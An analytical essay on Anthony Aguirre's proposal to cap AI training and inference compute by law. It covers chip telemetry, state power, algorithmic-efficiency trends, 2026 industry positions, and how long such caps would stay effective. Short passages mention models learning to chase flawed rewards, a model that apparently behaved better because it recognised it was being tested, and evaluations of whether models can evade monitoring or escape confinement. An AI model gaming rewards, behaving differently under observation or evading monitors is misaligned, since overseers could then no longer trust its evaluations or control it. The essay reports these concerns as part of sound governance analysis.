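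In the last stage, the chips send their figures directly to the agency, so it no longer has to trust a company or government to pass them on. The agency and the member countries agree on caps, which become law in each country. They can lower the caps if better algorithms make them too high, or raise them if someone finds a way to guarantee safety. This stage depends more than the others on the hardware that is furthest from ready.

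### Privacy, state power and cheating

Aguirre expects objections about surveillance. He answers that oversight could be limited to telemetry (automatic readings of how much the chips compute), with no access to models or data. Anyone could inspect the monitoring software to confirm that it records nothing else.

This answer works well for the speed and total computation of a cluster, but less well for his own counting rules, which require a regulator to know whether a model learned from another model and how much compute went into that other model. Readings from the chips can't show this. CNAS describes using a secure area of the chip to certify facts about a training run without revealing the data. The caps could therefore be both strict and private, but only with some of the least mature technology. Until that technology matures, regulators would have to choose between inspecting companies'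 records and trusting their word.

The objection about state power is harder to answer. In a note, Aguirre concedes that within a country his plan looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation", because the government would have a great deal of control over how people use computing power. He thinks this is much safer than governments merging with AI companies and taking over the most powerful software. He may be right, but a government could do both. A government that can switch off any large cluster could also use that power against a company or a political opponent for reasons unrelated to AI risk. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

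Aguirre mentions only in passing that a license could require signatures from several governors as a safeguard. If it needed three out of five, no government could approve a cluster or shut one down alone. But the US and China would each have to accept that a group of outsiders could switch off its data centers. This would probably include military ones, since Aguirre criticizes the EU's AI Act for exempting military AI.

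Finally, a country might sign the agreement and cheat. Aguirre replies that the hardware would reveal the cheating, and that a government has little reason to want superintelligence if it expects to lose control of it. The second reply doesn't cover a government that only claims to expect this, or one that wants to go slightly over the cap for a military advantage and expects to stop there. The agreement would therefore depend mostly on verification. O'Gara and colleagues point out that good evidence of compliance also helps honest parties, who might otherwise cheat because they suspect that everyone else does.

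The Horinger site shows how much outsiders can see without any cooperation. Cottier and Bye found four buildings with dense cooling equipment in satellite images, and concluded from moving fans and water vapor that some were in use. They estimated the site's power from the size and number of the cooling units, but their 90% range for its computing capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Satellites can reveal a large undeclared data center, but they can't show whether a training run inside it stopped at 10^27 FLOP. Computing spread over many places is even harder to verify.

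### The politics in late 2026

When Aguirre published his essay, few people in the AI industry were calling for hard limits. By October 2026 the idea had supporters at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports that several speakers said it might be necessary to limit how intelligent AI systems become. They gave few details, and the conference rules prevented Newton from naming them. His own list of possible methods includes limits on a system's compute and on how many copies of itself it can run, which is close to Aguirre's proposal. He also points out that the means of enforcement don't exist yet, that no company or country could impose such limits alone, and that the US government actively opposes them.

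Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for "some kind of 'speed limit'" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Aguirre worries about the same runaway process, but Amodei's limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one, rather than a cap on operations per second. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait in November, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and says that developers need to stop, not slow down.

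A waiting period targets the runaway more directly than a compute cap does, but it is harder to check from outside, because counting operations doesn't show whether a company's researchers are using last week's model. To address this, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. For authoritarian countries, he proposes coordination "to the extent this is possible" and acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. Chips that report their own use might help more there than evaluators, because a government could keep evaluators out.

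Amodei also rejects Aguirre's central premise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also writes that he believes developers can build it safely, so he supports slowing down but not a ban. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of a company that is winning the race. Aguirre's caps would at least be set by law and be the same for everyone.

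Amodei has since outlined his own law, which would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Its fifth principle is pacing the frontier, meaning that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it.

Aguirre's first two stages don't need new legislation, because a president could begin the pause and order the registration of training runs, so they depend on having a president who wants to do this. The Trump administration, as Newton describes it, has wavered between setting up what amounts to a licensing system for frontier models and publicly urging American companies to speed up. It has taken one small step toward the cooperation that the third stage requires, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds.

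## Whether the caps would stay effective

Counting computation and enforcing the caps would achieve little if developers could build superintelligence within them. In a note to his essay, Aguirre cites a study of image recognition, where the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

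Over five years, that rate compounds to a factor of about 98. A developer who stayed at 10^27 FLOP could then do what would have taken about 10^29 FLOP at the start. The cap would have to fall to about 10^25 FLOP to keep its original effect, and at that level Aguirre's plan currently requires only a report.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Language models seem to improve at least this quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold each year. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains. After five years, the equivalent cap would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP with threefold yearly gains. With tenfold gains it would be 10^22 FLOP, which a single H100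 at full speed could perform in 116 days.

These rates are hard to apply to a cap, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a real example when they tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested at small scale or took from the literature accounted for less than a hundredfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale.

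The usual way of measuring progress therefore overstates what developers would gain if a cap stopped their runs from growing. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next, and its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model. The new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used them with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might need just 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so a company capped at 10^25 FLOP would gain 2.5-fold.

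Davidson thinks the difference is probably small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, before their runs have grown much. But a cap would hold the size of runs fixed for years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, acknowledges that algorithmic progress might be much slower if developers couldn't increase training compute, because they would miss out on methods that only work at new scales. A cap might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective, though only for developers who have reached it. Lowering the cap would also remove some of the gains that depend on large runs, so it might not have to fall quite as far as the simple calculation suggests.

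### What frontier models use now

Since Aguirre proposed a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, some developers have come close to it. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train each of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and in October 2026 The New York Times gave a figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Based on these figures alone, it seems the cap would soon stop the largest training runs.

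Anthropic's figures suggest otherwise. In early 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). But on December 4, 2026, two of its co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

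If Kaplan is right, a company could build the most capable AI in the world with a tenth of the compute that a cap of 10^27 allows. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, but a cap that doesn't constrain the leading companies can't be relied on to prevent it.

Anthropic did not say which of its models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so its largest ones may have used more. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and noted that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. He guesses that the company's next big run, which it has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's cap would forbid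 that run but would still allow Anthropic to train many more models of the size it released in 2026.

Aguirre's counting rules might make the cap stricter than these figures suggest. For instance, if Anthropic distilled one of its smaller models from a larger one, as Nesov speculates, the compute used to train both would count toward the smaller model's total. A self-improving series of models would also share a single allowance, though it could include ten generations at 10^26 FLOP each before reaching the cap.

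However, the rules don't cover the main source of efficiency gains. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Aguirre would count synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but not discarded experiments. A capped company could use its spare chips for such experiments and apply what it learned to get more from each legal run. Limiting the total compute a company uses for research would close this gap, but this would be a much broader restriction than Aguirre proposes.

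Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended using training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, but advised against using it alone to decide what developers must do. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, was more critical, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Both arguments apply more strongly to a ban than to a reporting rule. Even as a filter, California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP now misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026.

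### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Capability increasingly comes from what developers do after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before it. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

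Kaplan's disclosure shows this more directly. The table lists each model's pretraining loss and its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, so lower is better. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so their losses can't be compared.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
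|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A limit on pretraining would have missed this improvement. Aguirre's training cap would at least have counted the compute behind it, since he includes every stage of training. But a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one spent on pretraining, and a single cap on both can't account for that difference or for how it will change as methods improve.

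Reasoning models also gain capability by doing more computation for each answer, which the inference cap should limit. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the quality-adjusted price of AI inference was falling by about half each year, but that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, but this suggests that hard tasks still take a lot of it, so a speed limit could slow them down.

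The inference cap would also weaken over time. By Aguirre's estimates, o3 running at the cap would solve abstract puzzles at roughly human speed. If the compute needed for those puzzles fell at the image-recognition rate, after two years the same cap would permit about six times human speed. The cap also doesn't stop a system from running for months at a permitted speed. A limit on Output Compute would eventually stop it, but a system trained with only 10^26 FLOP could still run for about 104 days at the maximum legal speed before reaching that limit.

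### Cheaper hardware

Falling chip prices make the caps harder to enforce even if AI systems continue to need the same amount of compute. Aguirre cites a finding that the cost of a given level of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. He estimates that a cluster at his reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s costs around $5 million. At that rate of decline, it would cost about $840,000 after five years and $140,000 after ten, which many small companies could afford. Aguirre accepts that the rules would cover smaller and smaller clusters over time, and might eventually cover individual chips.

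Better algorithms make this worse, because governments would have to lower the caps just as hardware got cheaper. If they lowered the caps and reporting thresholds a hundredfold, reporting would start at 10^16 FLOP/s, a speed that consumer graphics cards might reach by the mid-2030s. Aguirre's claim that the plan would affect only a few large companies would then no longer hold.

Secret projects would become easier too. In the same LessWrong discussion, backslashN points to Plan A, a proposed framework under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances while inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. Plan A works only while small, unmonitored clusters are too weak to be dangerous. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s, an eighth of the estimated capacity of the Horinger data center, would take about four months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Nesov replies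 that the danger depends on how much compute the most harmful capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so a rival using them would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

### Lowering the cap

Aguirre's main answer to algorithmic progress is to lower the caps, which he calls "adjustable as appropriate". In principle this works if regulators can measure the progress. To do that, they would need the results of companies' internal experiments, which the companies have little reason to share if sharing them leads to a stricter limit.

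Governments that lowered the training cap would also have to outlaw models that people already use. If the cap fell from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained legally with 5 × 10^26 would become illegal. Governments could exempt existing models, but the companies that owned them would then have an advantage that no newcomer could legally match. Aguirre warns that it is "exceedingly difficult to roll back" a system after its deployment. That is a good reason to start with a low cap, but he proposed starting with one higher than the computation used to train any existing model.

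### Limits on something other than compute

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies each adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms lower loss, so a company that became more efficient would reach a loss limit sooner. This is an advantage over a compute cap, under which the company would get a better model for the same FLOP. A company can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives some warning.

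Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. He objects first that a limit allowing o3 could have blocked GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but was less capable, as the table illustrates. He also objects that companies could make their loss look worse without harming their products, for example by changing how training ends or what the model learns to predict. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss.

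Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining could push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Errors in the rewards developers set can teach a model to chase scores and misbehave, and heavy training amplifies the effect. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Aguirre's cap might create a milder version of this problem because it counts pretraining and reinforcement learning equally. Developers would choose whichever mix gave the most capability per FLOP, which might not be the safest.

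Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's worries, that companies could use the time a pretraining limit gives them to find better training methods. They could do the same under a compute cap.

The relationship between loss and capability isn't stable either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But Radar Digital noted in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that capability gains did not speed up to match.

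In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan would rather track the capability of finished models, test whether they can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is accelerating AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. These evaluators would also have to test unreleased models, since Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, about seven points above Fable 5.2.

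These measures are much closer than compute to what Aguirre fears, and better algorithms wouldn't make them obsolete. But evaluators can only test a model that already exists, while a developer can estimate the compute for a run before it starts. If the model is a superintelligence, the test comes too late. Aguirre similarly calls it "a dangerous road" to develop systems and only then decide whether they are unsafe. Evaluators could reduce the risk by stopping development well below the dangerous level, as long as capability didn't jump past that safety margin between tests.

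Governments could also ban some kinds of AI outright. Aguirre would forbid systems designed to replicate themselves, escape confinement or improve themselves autonomously, however much compute they use, and he says *A Narrow Path* relies on such bans. They express the aim more directly than compute caps do, but a chip can't measure compliance with them. Inspectors would need access to code and research records, and Aguirre turned to compute because of this difficulty.

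### How much time a cap could buy

Aguirre writes that over the next decade the caps will become harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant, and that a system based on risk or capability may have to replace them. He argues that they would provide "valuable time and crucial control" in the meantime. Governments would gain experience in counting compute and would already have an international agency when they needed stricter rules.

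How long a cap would stay effective depends on how far it is below the compute that superintelligence would need with today's methods, and on how quickly methods improve. The table shows how long a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP would stay effective if methods keep improving at a steady rate.

| Compute needed with today's methods | Need falls 2.5-fold a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP or less | No time | No time | No time |
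| 10^28 FLOP | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10^29 FLOP | 5 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10^30 FLOP | 7.5 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

A cap would delay developers by less than the time it held, because some of that time would pass without a cap too. Suppose that uncapped training runs would grow threefold a year while methods also improved threefold. Without a cap, developers starting at 10^27 FLOP would then reach the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP in 2.1 years, so a cap that held for 4.2 years would delay them by only 2.1. Ansari estimated that developing and installing the most secure chip controls would take five and a half to eight years. Unless superintelligence needs a great deal of compute, a fixed cap would probably lose its effect before that hardware was ready, and governments would have to rely on weaker controls for as long as the cap worked.

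A temporary cap could also cause a sudden jump when it ends, because developers would apply years of better methods to much larger runs. OpenAI may have gone through something similar by accident. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, attributes the sharp fall in the company's loss in 2026 to two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining, followed by a rapid catch-up once it solved the problem. This is one user's reading of public information, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham consider other explanations. But if it is right, governments would need to raise a cap gradually, or have the stricter regime in place before lifting it.
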